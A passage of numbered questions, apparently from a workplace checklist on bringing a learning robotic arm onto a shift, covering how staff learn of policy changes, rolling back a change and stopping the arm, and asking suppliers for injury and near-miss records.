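9. How will people on the shift find out that the policy has changed? This includes temporary staff. In the Ohio data, 98 claims came from agency workers in manufacturing.
10. Can the shift go back to yesterday's policy, and who decides? A worker who finds the new movements alarming should be able to stop the arm without having to prove that it broke a limit.
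11. Where has this exact combination of arm, learning software and protected check worked beside people, and for how long? Ask for the injuries and near misses as well as the hours. If the answer is "nowhere yet", the site is running the first trial and should have the supplier's engineers present for it.
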